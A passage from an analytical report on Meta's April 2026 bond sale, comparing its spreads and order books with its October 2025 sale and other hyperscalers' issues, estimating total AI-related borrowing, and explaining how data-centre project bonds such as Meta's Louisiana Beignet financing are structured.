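| 3 to 5 years | 43 | 66 | 95 | 53 (5-year) |
| 5 to 7 years | 48 | 76 | 105 | 68 (7-year) |
| 7 to 10 years | 54 | 83 | 111 | 90 (10-year) |
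| Over 10 years | 75 | 82 | 124 | 122, 132 and 147 |

Meta paid a little more on its five-year note than other AA-rated companies. It paid more on its ten-year note than the average A-rated company, and about as much on its longest notes as companies rated BBB, the lowest investment-grade category.

That comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. The index figures are averages across many older bonds, and new bonds usually pay a little extra. Meta is also at the bottom of the AA group, and the "over 10 years" group includes many bonds that mature in far less than forty years. The comparison therefore suits the twenty-year note best and the forty-year note least. But even the twenty-year note's spread was 47 points above the AA average, and these differences could hardly explain a gap that large.

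Meta paid a wider spread over Treasuries on its thirty-year bonds in April 2026 than Oracle had in September 2025, even though Oracle's credit rating was much weaker. Oracle sold its thirty-year bonds at a spread of 125 basis points, according to PitchBook, though that had widened to 158 by the end of October.

The April sale otherwise came at a fairly good time for borrowers. The average spread on the corporate bonds that S&P Dow Jones Indices tracks had fallen by 10 basis points during the month. Henderson attributes the fall partly to higher Treasury yields, which attract investors who need income. An insurer that wants to earn 6% may care little how much of that comes from the Treasury yield and how much from the spread. Rising Treasury yields can therefore push spreads down, but the spreads on Meta's long-term bonds still rose.

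The market averages rule out a general rise in the price of credit, but they do not show whether investors were reacting to the amount of AI debt or to Meta's own spending plans. Either could raise Meta's spreads without affecting those of most other companies.

### From price talk to the final spread

The final spread in April was high because the banks opened with high price talk. They attracted plenty of orders and cut the spread by the usual amount. A high final spread can also result when banks open with modest price talk but get too few orders to lower it.

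In October, the banks first offered the forty-year note at a spread of about 140 basis points, according to a Bloomberg story carried by The Edge Singapore, and finished at 110. In April they started at up to 180 and finished at 147. They cut the opening spread by 30 points, or 21%, in October and by at most 33 points, or 18%, in April. The average cut across all investment-grade bonds sold in dollars that week was 29.6 basis points, by MNI's count.

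The forty-year note was about 40 basis points more expensive for Meta than in October before the banks had counted any orders, and 37 basis points more expensive once the bidding had finished. The banks had already judged that Meta would have to pay more, based on where its existing bonds were trading and their regular conversations with large investors. Investors did not drive up Meta's borrowing cost by refusing the notes on the day.

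Opening spreads are an imperfect measure of what investors want, though, because underwriters deliberately start high, and higher still when a bond is hard to value. Meta's bonds may well have been hard to value the day after the company unexpectedly raised its spending forecast. The reported figure of 180 was also an upper limit, so the actual cut may have been smaller.

Meta had also set out to raise at least $25 billion in October, The Edge Singapore reported, and sold $30 billion. A borrower with more orders than it needs can sell more bonds or press for a lower spread, and in October Meta did both. In April it stopped at $25 billion, the top of the range that people with knowledge of the sale had given Bloomberg.

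### How much of the spread was a discount for new bonds

A company usually has to offer a slightly higher yield on new bonds than on its existing ones, because investors need a reason to buy a large amount at once when they could buy the old bonds. This extra yield is called the new-issue concession. If a company's thirty-year bonds trade at 100 basis points over Treasuries and it sells new thirty-year bonds at 106, the concession is 6 basis points, and the other 100 are the spread investors already require from that company.

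A large concession would mean that investors struggled to absorb this particular sale, while a small concession on top of a high spread would mean that they had already become more wary of all of Meta's debt.

Meta's existing notes due in 2054 allow a rough estimate of the concession in October, because they were close in length to the new thirty-year notes. PitchBook reports that they had recently traded at 94 basis points over Treasuries. The new notes were priced at 98, which suggests a concession of 4 basis points. But the spread on the old notes had widened by 10 basis points that day. Measured against the previous day's level of 84, the concession was 14.

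Neither answer is wrong. News of a $30 billion sale can push down the price of a company's old bonds, because investors sell them to make room for the new ones. The calculation then leaves out part of the real concession. In October, some of the 10 points probably also reflected Meta's results, which investors had seen the evening before. The DESK's *Origination*, an account of the October sale, reports that spreads on the new notes narrowed in early trading, so the notes had been sold slightly cheap, as Siani found new bonds typically are.

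A reliable figure for Meta's April concession is harder to find. Henderson describes concessions across the market that month as low. MNI compared the pricing of several new bonds that week with its own fair-value estimates. The Dutch insurer Aegon paid 8 basis points more than the estimate and the Californian utility Edison International paid 7 less, but MNI's review includes no such estimate for Meta's bonds. MNI also reported that spreads on Meta's existing medium-term bonds widened by 8 basis points over the week, compared with an average of 1 for technology, media and telecommunications companies.

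Even if Meta paid a concession 10 basis points larger than in October, which is a generous guess, investors would still have been demanding about 25 basis points more on its existing long-term debt than six months earlier. Most of the April increase therefore probably came from a rise in what investors charged Meta generally, and only a small part from the extra yield needed to sell so much debt at once.

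### What it adds to Meta's costs

About $270 million of the $1.43 billion in yearly interest is the spread, the extra Meta pays over Treasury yields. The Treasury would have paid the other $1.16 billion or so to borrow the same amounts for similar periods.

Meta's operating income, its profit before interest and tax, was $22.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the company expected its full-year figure to exceed that of 2025. At the first-quarter rate, Meta earned enough to cover a year's interest on the April notes in less than six days. Covering the $57 million of that interest due to wider spreads took five to six hours. The year's interest was about 1% of Meta's planned capex of $125 billion to $145 billion, and the part due to wider spreads was less than 0.05%.

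Operating income then fell to $18.8 billion in the second quarter (Meta) and to $13 billion in the third, when the legal settlement reduced it by $9.9 billion, as AlphaSense's *Meta Platforms Inc Earnings* (2026) reports. Interest on the April notes is about $360 million a quarter, equal to 1.6% of operating income in the first quarter and less than 3% in the third. The October notes add $1.54 billion a year, bringing the interest on both sales to just under $3 billion a year.

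Borrowing would have to become much more expensive before interest alone made Meta reconsider its plans. An extra percentage point of spread on all $25 billion would cost $250 million a year, about one day of operating income at the first-quarter rate. Spreads rose much further later in the year, and in November 2026 Meta paid a spread of 220 basis points on thirty-year debt, according to the German-language report *Meta Anleihe* (2026).

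If Meta leaves every note outstanding until maturity, the wider spreads will add about $1.55 billion to its interest costs over forty years. Holders of the twenty-, thirty- and forty-year notes will receive 95% of that. The present value of the extra payments is considerably smaller.

Meta would find it hard to escape such payments by refinancing if spreads fell, because the October term sheet makes early repayment expensive. Under a provision known as a make-whole call, Meta can repay a note before the last few months of its life only by paying lenders the present value of the remaining interest and principal, discounted at the Treasury yield plus 10 to 20 basis points. The forty-year note was sold at a spread of 110 basis points, and the lower discount rate raises the price of repaying it. Repayment straight after the sale would have cost about $116 for each $100 borrowed. This protects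 lenders, and one investor told Bloomberg that the lack of a similar protection was one reason for turning down the bonds for Oracle's data centre in Michigan.

Make-whole calls do not protect lenders against a fall in the market price of their bonds. The investors who bought Meta's forty-year notes in October accepted 5.76% a year, and six months later Meta was offering new buyers about 6.45%. If the old notes traded at the same yield as the new ones, each $100 of face value was worth about $90, and the October buyers had earned less than $3 in interest. The rise in Meta's spread alone would have lowered the price to about $94, so a little over half of their paper loss came from the market's changed view of Meta and the rest from higher Treasury yields.

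## Did investors want Meta's bonds less than before?

Investors wanted Meta's bonds somewhat less in April 2026 than in October 2025. They placed fewer orders even though the banks opened the bidding at a higher spread. Meta still had far more willing lenders than it needed. Order books are also a poor measure of real demand.

### From $125 billion to $96 billion

Orders peaked $29 billion lower in April than in October, a fall of 23%. Meta was also selling 17% fewer bonds, so the cover ratio fell by much less:

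October: 125 ÷ 30 ≈ 4.2
April: 96 ÷ 25 ≈ 3.8

Meta would have needed about $104 billion of orders in April to match October's ratio of orders to bonds sold. By this measure, the smaller sale accounts for $21 billion of the drop in orders, and weaker demand for only $8 billion.

This comparison makes April look better than it was, though, because Meta enlarged the October sale after seeing the orders. When Bloomberg Law's *Meta's Jumbo Bond Sale Draws Record $125 Billion of Orders* (2025) appeared, shortly after noon in New York, the market still expected a sale of at least $25 billion, which gave a ratio of 5. Meta then sold another $5 billion of bonds, which lowered the ratio to 4.2 without any investor losing interest. Meta did not enlarge the April sale, whose size it had set at $25 billion by the time Bloomberg Law's *Meta Gets $96 Billion of Orders for Latest Jumbo Bond Sale* (2026)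 appeared early that afternoon. If investors expected a $25 billion sale on both days, demand fell by the full 23%. If they had guessed in October that the sale would grow, demand fell by less, though probably by more than the 8% drop in the cover ratio.

Both order figures are peaks. Credit Flow Research's *CFR CREDIT CLOSE* (2025) puts the final book in October at $116 billion, or 3.9 times the amount sold. Comparing that final figure with April's peak of 3.8 times would wrongly suggest that demand had barely changed.

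The size of April's final order book has to be estimated. In October, investors withdrew only 7% of their orders as the banks cut the spreads. The same rate in April would have left $89 billion of orders, or 3.6 times the amount sold. At the average rate of 18.6% that Hotchkiss and colleagues found, $78 billion would have remained, or 3.1 times the amount sold. Withdrawals were higher in early February 2026, averaging 28.8% over a week, according to Informa Connect's market commentary *Brain and Brawn*. At that rate, Meta would have kept $68 billion of orders, or 2.7 times the amount sold.

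### How other hyperscalers' sales compared

Three other hyperscalers had sold large amounts of dollar bonds since October.

| Sale | First expected | Sold | Peak book | Final book | Peak cover | Final cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, October 2025 | $25bn | $30bn | $125bn | $116bn | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Amazon, November 2025 | – | $15bn | about $80bn | about $40bn | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Oracle, February 2026 | $20–25bn | $25bn | $129bn | $109bn | 5.2 | 4.3 |
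| Alphabet, February 2026 | $15bn | $20bn | over $100bn | under $101bn | over 5 | – |
| Amazon, March 2026 | $25–30bn | $37bn | about $126bn | $119bn | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Meta, April 2026 | $20–25bn | $25bn | $96bn | – | 3.8 | – |

Oracle's figures come from Informa Connect's *Big Volume From a Thin Calendar* (2026), which gives the peak and final books for each of the eight parts of the sale. For Alphabet, Bloomberg's *Alphabet Set to Raise $20 Billion From US Dollar Bond Sale* (2026) reported a peak of more than $100 billion. Alphabet's final book must have been below $101 billion, because the sale is missing from a ranking of the largest final books in MUFG's *Corporate Credit Notably Resilient to Formidable Structural Headwinds* (2026). Amazon led that ranking with $119 billion in March. Transport Topics' *Amazon Raises $37B From US Bond Sale That Could Hit $50B* had reported about $126 billion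 of orders during the sale, probably at or near the peak. Oracle therefore held the record for a peak book, and Amazon held the record for a final one.

Amazon's March sale shows that the cover ratio alone can be a misleading measure of demand. Its peak ratio of 3.4 was lower than Meta's in April, yet MUFG, a Japanese bank, described the sale as setting several records. The ratio was low because Amazon had used the strong demand to sell more bonds than it first planned.

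Comparing orders with the amount first expected avoids this problem, at least roughly. Alphabet's peak orders were more than six times that amount. Oracle's were at least five times, and Meta's October orders were about five times. Amazon's March orders were between 4.2 and 5 times, and Meta's April orders were between 3.8 and 4.8 times. By this measure, demand was probably weakest for Meta's April sale, though it may have been close to demand for Amazon's.

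Amazon had fared worse on 17 November, when it attracted about $80 billion of initial orders and lost around half of them as the banks cut the spread, according to the credit news service 9fin. Bankers told 9fin that the large supply of new bonds had allowed investors to be choosier. On the same day, investors withdrew about 40% of their orders from several corporate bond sales after seeing the final terms, according to The Star's *AI bubble, growth fears hit US credit markets* (2025). Oracle set its record less than three months after these signs of fatigue, so one disappointing sale is weak evidence of a lasting change.

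Combining different companies' sales into a single trend is also risky. Apollo's *Cover ratios for hyperscaler bonds declining* (2026) shows the ratio falling from nearly 5 in February to below 2 in July, with Meta's April figure in between. But BNY's *Hyperscaler issuance tests long-end UST demand* (2026) points out that such a trend depends heavily on which company sells when. Meta's own two sales are a safer comparison, because the borrower, the banks and the lengths of the notes were the same.

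### Why investors ask for more than they want

Investors pad their orders when they ask for more bonds than they want because they expect to be cut back. Less padding can shrink the order book even when demand has not changed. If funds together want $40 billion of a new bond and expect to receive a third of what they request, they will order $120 billion. If they expect to receive 40% instead, they will order $100 billion, a sixth less, although they still want $40 billion.

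Padding therefore magnifies changes in investor sentiment. When investors think a bond will be popular, they expect smaller allocations and raise their orders, which makes the bond look even more popular. The reverse happens when they expect weak demand. In October, buyers received on average about 26% of their final orders, so they had reason to pad again in April. If they padded less, they probably expected less competition for the notes. Some of the $29 billion drop may reflect what investors believed about one another's demand.

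In extreme cases, peak orders can be a poor measure of demand. Spain received €130 billion of orders for a €10 billion bond sale before they shrank to €55 billion, according to GlobalCapital's *The killer app to end order inflation*. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, sold $12 billion of bonds after orders had touched $100 billion. Demand then disappeared and the bonds fell below their issue price, according to GlobalCapital's *Order inflation takes blame for Aramco bond slide*. European Union rules have prohibited padding orders since July 2016, but GlobalCapital's *I like big books and I cannot lie* took Aramco's order book as proof that investors still did it.

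Padding an order is risky for the investor. *Orderbook demand for corporate bonds* (Krebbers, Marshall and colleagues, 2022) explains that orders become binding once the banks close the book. An investor who backs out after that breaches a contract and may be less welcome at the banks' later sales. A fund that orders three times what it wants could therefore have to buy the full amount if other investors drop out first. This risk limits padding most when investors doubt that a sale will be popular.

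Research on allocation helps explain why investors take the risk. Nikolova and colleagues found that underwriters favoured investors who traded with them, especially when there was more competition for the bonds. The study did not measure padding, but its results suggest that an investor without close ties to the bank has little chance of a generous allocation in a crowded sale, and so has more reason to exaggerate its order.

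Mutual funds face similar incentives. *The performance of corporate bond mutual funds* found that the funds that bought new issues most actively outperformed less active ones. Underwriters repeatedly steered underpriced bonds to the fund families they had stronger relationships with. Since an allocation is worth money and banks don't allocate bonds simply in proportion to orders, investors have little reason to state exactly how many bonds they want.

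Outsiders cannot easily check these totals in the United States. Krebbers and colleagues note that American banks typically share order-book figures only by word of mouth, because if they published them, they would have to register the information with the regulator and include it in the offering documents. Bloomberg attributed both of its figures for Meta to people with knowledge of the sales.

### Why a large book can mean a generous price

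Orders also depend on the yield a bond offers and how indebted the borrower is. Krebbers and colleagues studied 1,846 investment-grade euro bonds that 408 western European companies sold between 2001 and 2020. Investors placed more orders for bonds with higher spreads and fewer for bonds from companies with more debt relative to their size.

Oracle's and Alphabet's bond sales, a week apart in February, illustrate how a higher spread can attract orders despite investors' worries about a company. Oracle had the bigger order book, but it paid a spread of 195 basis points on its forty-year notes, while Alphabet paid 95. Axios' *Google and Big Tech are on a borrowing spree* (2026) reported that investors were more worried about Oracle, and quoted a bond editor at PitchBook who described Alphabet's spreads as "very, very skinny."

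Oracle also had the advantage of having just announced how much it planned to raise in 2026, up to $50 billion from bonds and shares together. TwentyFour Asset Management's *Oracle clears the supply cloud with record demand* argued that investors had been demanding wider spreads because they did not know how much debt was coming, and that the announcement removed much of the uncertainty. But by the end of the week, spreads on Oracle's new long bonds had widened by 15 to 20 basis points.

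Meta also offered buyers a large new-issue concession in its October sale. Credit Flow Research estimated it at 13 to 17 basis points across the six parts, compared with 2 to 10 for other companies' bonds that day. Siani found that buyers of new bonds respond more strongly to the concession than to the rest of the spread. Some of the record $125 billion in orders was therefore a response to the concession. Oracle's order book in February was even larger, although its average concession was slightly below zero.

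October's orders were unusually firm, however. As the banks cut the spreads, Meta lost 8% of its orders for the twenty-, thirty- and forty-year notes and 7% of those for the shorter notes. Oracle lost 23% and 11%, respectively. Most of Meta's buyers in October were evidently still willing to lend for decades at the lower final spread, even if many had asked for more bonds than they wanted.

Returning to the market so soon may have reduced orders for Meta's bonds in April. Krebbers and colleagues found that demand was lower for very frequent borrowers and for first-time borrowers. They suggest that investors who already own a company's bonds gain less diversification from buying more. But frequent borrowing does not always reduce orders, at least over two sales. Amazon returned to the market in March, less than four months after its difficult November sale, and drew a much larger order book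 for a much larger sale.

### Shares and default swaps on 30 April

The fall of nearly 9% in Meta's shares on the day of the April sale is weak evidence that lenders were losing interest too. Meta's shares had fallen even further on the day of the October sale, by as much as 14% during trading, according to NDTV Profit's *Meta Defies AI Spending Gloom With Its Record-Breaking Bond Sale*, yet bond investors placed a record number of orders that day. Oracle's shares also sank to a nine-month low despite its record order book, according to IFR's *US$50bn funding blitz shows Oracle's market access* (2026).

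The price of Meta's credit default swaps is more relevant here, because it depends directly on the risk of default. A credit default swap pays out if a borrower fails to repay. If protection costs 60 basis points, insuring $10 million of bonds costs $60,000 a year. The price rises when more investors want protection.

The record price that HK01 reported for Meta's swaps on 30 April has limited significance because Meta had no bonds before August 2022. Buyers of protection may also be buying the company's bonds. For example, a bank or fund may buy new Meta notes and insure half of them to stay within its limits, which adds to the order book and raises the price of the swaps. Still, hedging costs money, and investors have less need of it when they are entirely comfortable with a borrower.

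Credit analysts were somewhat uneasy as well. MNI judged Meta's and Microsoft's first-quarter results "modestly credit negative" and Alphabet's and Amazon's neutral. S&P left its outlook on Meta stable but said the investment in AI was "starting to affect credit metrics", according to a Reuters story carried by the radio station KFGO (2026).

Investors ordered less in April than in October, even though they had more time to prepare. Trzcinka, the fund manager who expected demand to hold in April, told Bloomberg that the market had "highly anticipated" new hyperscaler bonds after the results, Advisor Perspectives reported. By contrast, Credit Flow Research had the impression that Meta's October sale surprised most people.

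Some buyers were also cautious back in October. Robert Cohen, who ran developed-market credit at the fund manager DoubleLine, was then buying AI debt only in small amounts and preferred deals with some form of guarantee, though he said markets would readily finance well-structured deals. Since some buyers were already this careful on the day of a record order book, similar remarks in April are weak evidence that demand had fallen.

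### Why shareholders and lenders can disagree

Meta's lenders can receive only the promised interest and principal, however successful the company becomes. Shareholders own whatever is left after lenders are paid, so their gains from Meta's investments have no limit, but they also bear the first losses.

Suppose a company's business will be worth $100 next year and it owes $10, so its shareholders' stake is worth $90. Its managers then begin a costly project that is equally likely to leave the business worth $140 or $40. The shareholders will be left with $130 or $30, an average of $80, so their shares should fall by 11%. The lenders get their $10 in both cases and have no reason to worry.

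Now suppose the company owes $50 and the project is better, leaving the business worth either $180 or $40. The average value of the shareholders' stake rises from $50 to $65, because in the bad case they lose their stake but owe nothing more. The lenders receive either $50 or $40, an average of $45. The project is now good for shareholders but bad for lenders, who will demand a higher interest rate.

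In October Meta had little debt relative to its earnings. Dolan reported in *Creeping AI leverage may tap nerve in Treasuries* that, by Moody's measure, its debt in the middle of 2025 was only half a year's earnings. He also reported that the fall in Meta's shares had removed more than $150 billion from its market value in one day. Shareholders bore that loss, which was more than five times the $30 billion Meta borrowed. Steve Sosnick, chief strategist at the broker Interactive Brokers, argued that lenders cared more about the $30 billion of cash that Meta's operations had generated in the quarter. Part of the bad news for shareholders was a $15.9 billion tax charge, but it involved no cash payment and so did not reduce Meta's ability to repay.

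The forecast that upset shareholders in April was for higher capital expenditure, which leaves less cash to repay lenders if the investment fails. Meta was also adding debt. It was still far from the position of the company that owed $50, but it had moved closer. A five-year lender depends mostly on Meta's existing advertising business, while a forty-year lender depends much more on whether today's investments pay off. This fits April's spreads, which rose mainly on the long notes.

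### Fewer orders at a higher spread

There is a good case that the April sale was simply a success. Meta sold $25 billion of bonds in a day, the top of its range, and orders peaked at 3.8 times that amount. BNY's *IG issuance shatters record as investors focus on quality* (2026) gives a similar average, 4.03 times, for investment-grade sales in the first half of 2026. If Meta had lost half its orders, as Amazon did in November, it would still have had $48 billion, nearly twice what it needed. These figures show no sign that Meta had trouble borrowing.

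Meta received $29 billion less in orders than in October, even though the banks opened the forty-year notes at a spread about 40 basis points higher. If investors' appetite had been the same, the higher spread should have brought in more orders. This is the best evidence that demand had weakened. It holds whether the October orders are divided by $25 billion or $30 billion, because the cover ratio fell in both cases despite the higher spread.

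Competition from other bonds does not explain the drop. Companies sold $63 billion of investment-grade bonds in the week of the April sale, by MNI's count, about three times what banks had expected. Meta drew its record orders in October even though companies sold more that week, $79 billion, which was also about three times the forecast.

A shortage of new money is a more plausible explanation. In October, investors had put money into short- and medium-term investment-grade bond funds for 25 weeks in a row, the longest run in four years. In the week of the April sale, MNI reported only marginal inflows to dollar investment-grade funds. Fund managers with less new cash would place smaller orders even if they thought no worse of Meta. But a general shortage should have made other companies pay more too, whereas average investment-grade spreads had fallen during April. Weaker inflows may account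 for some of the missing orders, but most of the evidence points to a modest decline in demand for Meta's bonds in particular.

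## What was the $300 billion of AI debt, and what did lenders ask for in return?

The $300 billion that Bloomberg reported was probably total AI-related borrowing since the start of 2025. Hyperscalers had borrowed more than half of it directly, mostly through ordinary corporate bonds like Meta's. The lender protections that Bloomberg described were attached to other AI debt, especially bonds that finance a single data centre.

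### What Bloomberg counted

Bloomberg gave no start date or breakdown for the $300 billion. Five days before Meta's sale, *Oracle Wraps Up $16Bn Financing For Michigan Data Center* (Ranasinghe, 2026), which draws largely on Bloomberg's reporting, put the debt arranged for hyperscaler projects since the previous year at $290 billion or more. The two totals are so close that they probably come from the same count.

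The $300 billion could instead refer to 2026 alone. Goldman Sachs estimated that borrowers had issued nearly $500 billion of AI-related debt in 2026 by about the end of July, according to Business Today (2026). At that pace, around $70 billion a month, borrowers would have issued about $285 billion by the end of April. But the earlier article is better evidence, because Goldman may well have included kinds of debt that Bloomberg left out.

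Lenders would have a much better reason to tire of AI debt if the $300 billion was borrowed over four months rather than sixteen. The average would be $75 billion a month instead of about $19 billion.

Published figures for the main parts since January 2025 add up to roughly the right amount:

| Type of debt | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' own debt | 2025 | $70bn |
| Hyperscalers' own debt | January to March 2026 | $115bn |
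| Debt for Oracle's sites in Texas, Wisconsin, New Mexico and Michigan | 2025 to April 2026 | $70bn |
| Beignet bonds for Meta's site in Louisiana | October 2025 | $27bn |
| QTS bonds for a site leased to Microsoft | April 2026 | $5bn |
| High-yield debt for AI infrastructure | January to late April 2026 | $27bn |

The total is $314 billion, but this is only a rough check because the figures come from several sources that may define AI debt differently. The hyperscalers' own debt makes up 59% of the total, even without Meta's April notes.

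The table also omits most loans and private credit, for which no reliable totals exist. A leveraged loan is a loan to a company with a low credit rating. Banks usually sell these loans in pieces to funds. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, was offering one on the day of Meta's sale, but Bloomberg did not say how much such companies had borrowed this way.

Private credit is lending that investment funds and insurers negotiate with a borrower instead of buying bonds in a public sale. Global Finance's *The New Power Of Private Credit* cites a Bloomberg figure of more than $157 billion for investment-grade technology companies in the United States in the year to late September 2025. Some of that money was unrelated to AI. Adding all of it to the table would bring the total to more than $470 billion, so Bloomberg must have left out much of it or started counting later.

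Even the rating agencies see only part of this lending. "We only get to see what comes to us," David Tsui, who leads technology ratings at S&P, told The Information.

### Why other totals differ

Other organisations published totals in 2026 that ranged from $115 billion to nearly $500 billion. They were measuring different things:

| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
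| S&P | Debt of US hyperscalers themselves | January to March 2026 | $115bn |
| Bloomberg | AI debt of every kind | Probably January 2025 to April 2026 | $300bn |
| Bank of America | Bonds from AI companies | January to early July 2026 | $270bn |
| Goldman Sachs | AI-related debt | January to about the end of July 2026 | Nearly $500bn |

The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells* (2026) reports the narrowest figure, S&P's $115 billion. It covers only what the hyperscalers borrowed directly, so it should exclude the bonds for Meta's Louisiana site, which a separate company issued. Three sales in dollars, by Oracle, Alphabet and Amazon, account for $82 billion of it. The US high-tech sector issued 19% of all new debt from non-financial companies worldwide that quarter, more than any other sector.

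According to a Wall Street Journal story carried by the Hindustan Times (2026), Bank of America's count of $270 billion was almost double the amount for all of 2025. That implies at least $135 billion for 2025, whereas S&P counted $70 billion, so "AI companies" is evidently a much wider group than the hyperscalers. Goldman's count is $230 billion higher than Bank of America's. It ran a few weeks longer and was not limited to bonds, so loans and private credit probably make up much of the difference.

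These totals also overstate how much the companies owe, because a developer often borrows twice for the same building. It takes out a bank loan to pay for construction and later sells bonds to repay the loan. Bloomberg's *Microsoft-Tied Data Center Bond Sale Draws $12.5 Billion Demand* (2026) reports that the developer QTS planned to use part of its $4.6 billion bond sale to repay construction debt. If a developer borrows $4 billion from banks and replaces the loan with $4 billion of bonds, its new borrowing totals $8 billion, though it never owes more than $4 billion.

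This matters less for investor fatigue than it might seem, because the bond buyers are often not the banks that made the construction loan and still have to find new money for the second $4 billion.

### How a data-centre project bond works

A company that sells a project bond borrows against the future rent from one data centre. The developer first sets up a separate company solely to own the site. For example, RD Michigan Property Owner I LLC owns Oracle's site in Michigan. It belongs to a joint venture between the developer Related Digital and the investment firm Blackstone, according to Paul Hastings (2026), the law firm that advised the banks on the bonds.

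The new company signs a tenant to a long lease, usually before the building exists, and then borrows from bondholders. It uses most of the money for construction and keeps some in reserve, because it will owe interest long before it receives any rent. Once rent comes in, the company uses it to pay interest and principal, and its owners keep what is left.

If the rent stops, the bondholders can take over the site, which secures the debt. They usually have no claim on the developer's other assets. This limits the developer's losses, but it means lenders have to look closely at one building and one tenant.

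Lenders and rating agencies therefore study the lease more closely than almost anything else. According to *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), a briefing by Clifford Chance, a law firm that worked on the Louisiana and Michigan financings, they count only the rent for the initial lease period and give little or no credit for extensions the tenant can refuse. The debt cannot get a good rating if the tenant can leave at any time.

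Many leases also let the tenant pay less rent when the data centre fails to meet its service standards. Lenders want these reductions capped, because the interest on the bonds stays the same. They also prefer the tenant to pay for taxes, insurance and maintenance, so that the landlord does not have to cover rising costs out of the rent. Clifford Chance regards electricity as the main risk. If a tenant could cancel its lease because the grid supplied too little power, lenders would be left with a building that was hard to let to anyone else.

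Some project bonds have ratings much closer to their tenant's than others. If a highly rated company rents the site for the life of the bonds, or promises to cover any loss, the bonds' rating can be close to that company's. A risk in the structure, such as unfinished construction or a large final repayment, can lower the rating but still leave it investment grade. The bonds are usually rated junk when the tenant has no rating and no stronger company supports it from the start.

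### Meta's Louisiana data centre

The best-known project bonds are for Hyperion, a data-centre campus that Meta is building in Louisiana. Meta has 20% of the joint venture that owns the campus, and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl have the other 80% through a company called Beignet Investor. Beignet sold $27.3 billion of bonds in October 2025, two weeks before Meta's own $30 billion bond sale.

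The development will cost about $27 billion, and each side pays in proportion to its stake, according to Meta (2025). Beignet's share is therefore about $21.6 billion, or $5.7 billion less than it borrowed. The bonds pay 6.58% interest, or $1.8 billion a year, and Meta's leases do not begin until 2029. The extra $5.7 billion would cover about three years of interest, which is probably its main purpose.

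Beignet has to repay all the principal in instalments by May 2049, according to MTS's *Hyperion SPV ($27.3B), Annotated* (2026), an unsigned compilation of material on the deal. If it makes equal yearly payments of interest and principal for the twenty years from 2029, each will be

27.3 × 0.0658 ÷ (1 − 1/1.0658²⁰) ≈ $2.5 billion.

Meta's rent should cover the debt payments, but with little to spare. Meta (2026) puts the initial lease commitment at $12.31 billion over four years, or about $3.1 billion a year. If Beignet receives 80% of that, it will have $2.5 billion a year. MTS's estimate is slightly more comfortable, at $1.12 in income for each dollar due.

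Yet Meta has committed to only four years. It can extend the leases to a total of twenty years or leave at the end of any four-year period. When the first period ends in 2033, Beignet would still owe about $24 billion on the schedule above. A lender relying on the leases alone would be taking a large risk on the resale value of a campus designed for Meta.

Meta therefore gave a residual-value guarantee in case it leaves. The guaranteed value starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. Suppose the guaranteed value is $25 billion when Meta decides not to renew, and the campus is then worth $10 billion. Meta would pay the $15 billion difference if certain conditions are met.

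*Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms LLC*, by the environmental law group Earthjustice, describes what would follow. Beignet would sell the campus and use the proceeds to repay the bondholders first. Meta's guarantee would cover any shortfall, including Blue Owl's investment plus a profit, so it protects the owners as well as the lenders.

The guarantee covers the first sixteen years of operation, although the bonds run for about twenty. This gap is less dangerous than it looks, because the guarantee should still apply if Meta leaves at the end of the sixteenth year, and if Meta renews then, it has to pay rent for the final four years. It would be more dangerous if the guaranteed value fell faster than the debt, but MTS cites Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan as saying the guaranteed value stays above the debt throughout.

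Meta also took on most of the construction risk. According to *Study*, a blog post by the investor findvalue23, Meta pays costs above 105% of the budget and owes rent even if the buildings are late, though it later gets credit for that rent. S&P rated the bonds A+, only one step below Meta's own rating. It reasoned that the deal effectively moved all the construction risk to Meta, Global Finance reports.

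In return for these promises, Meta can leave after four years and keeps the venture's debt off its balance sheet. It has recorded no liability for the guarantee because it thinks it is unlikely to have to pay. It discloses a maximum possible loss on the venture of $46 billion, including its stake, the initial rent and the guarantee.

This flexibility was expensive. Beignet paid a spread of 225 basis points, while Meta paid 98 on its own thirty-year notes two weeks later. Findvalue23 estimates the extra cost at about $6.5 billion, assuming an extra percentage point on the full $27 billion for 24 years. That estimate is too high, because Beignet repays the debt gradually. On the repayment schedule above, an extra percentage point would cost about $4.4 billion.

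Investors received a guarantee from Meta and a much higher yield than Meta's ordinary lenders did. Fortune's *Meta's $27 billion bet turns AI compute into Wall Street's hottest new* (2025) reported that the yield was closer to that of junk bonds. Some of the extra yield compensated investors for buying a complicated bond with few buyers. The Information reports that Pimco, one of the world's largest bond managers, bought about $18 billion, or two-thirds of the total. Relying so heavily on one lender weakens a borrower's bargaining position.

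### Repaying in instalments

A data centre may be worth much less in fifteen years, and nobody knows whether investors will then be willing to refinance it. Amortisation protects lenders against both risks, since neither matters to them if the company has already repaid the debt out of rent.

Four project bonds from the spring of 2026 show how much the terms varied:

| Site | Amount | Who pays the rent | Coupon or spread | Repayment |
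|---|---|---|---|---|
| QTS, Georgia (April) | $4.6bn | Microsoft | 137.5 basis points | All at once, after ten years |
| Oracle site, Michigan (April) | $14bn | Oracle | 7.5% | Final payment in 2045 |
| Hut 8 River Bend, Louisiana (April) | $3.25bn | Fluidstack, with a backstop from Google | 6.192%, or 185 basis points | In instalments by 2042 |
| Hut 8 Beacon Point, Texas (June) | $4.25bn | A tenant rated AA- or higher | 165 basis points | In instalments |

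River Bend is the clearest example of amortisation. Hut 8, which develops power and data-centre sites, matched the bonds to the construction period and a fifteen-year lease (Chowdhry, 2026, *Hut 8*). Equal yearly debt payments over the lease would be about $339 million each. The lease is worth $7 billion, an average of $467 million a year, so the rent should comfortably cover the payments.

Without amortisation, Hut 8's company would owe only the interest, $201 million a year. Repaying principal protects the lenders but uses about $138 million a year in cash that Hut 8 could otherwise withdraw or invest in another site. The payments reduce the debt, but a fast-growing developer would much rather have the cash early.

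QTS offered no such protection. Proximo's *Blackstone's QTS launches Fayetteville bond refinancing* (2026) describes its bonds as ten-year and non-amortising. QTS will therefore still owe the full $4.6 billion when they mature, and will probably have to borrow again to repay it. At River Bend, equal payments would have reduced the debt from $3.25 billion to $1.4 billion after ten years of rent.

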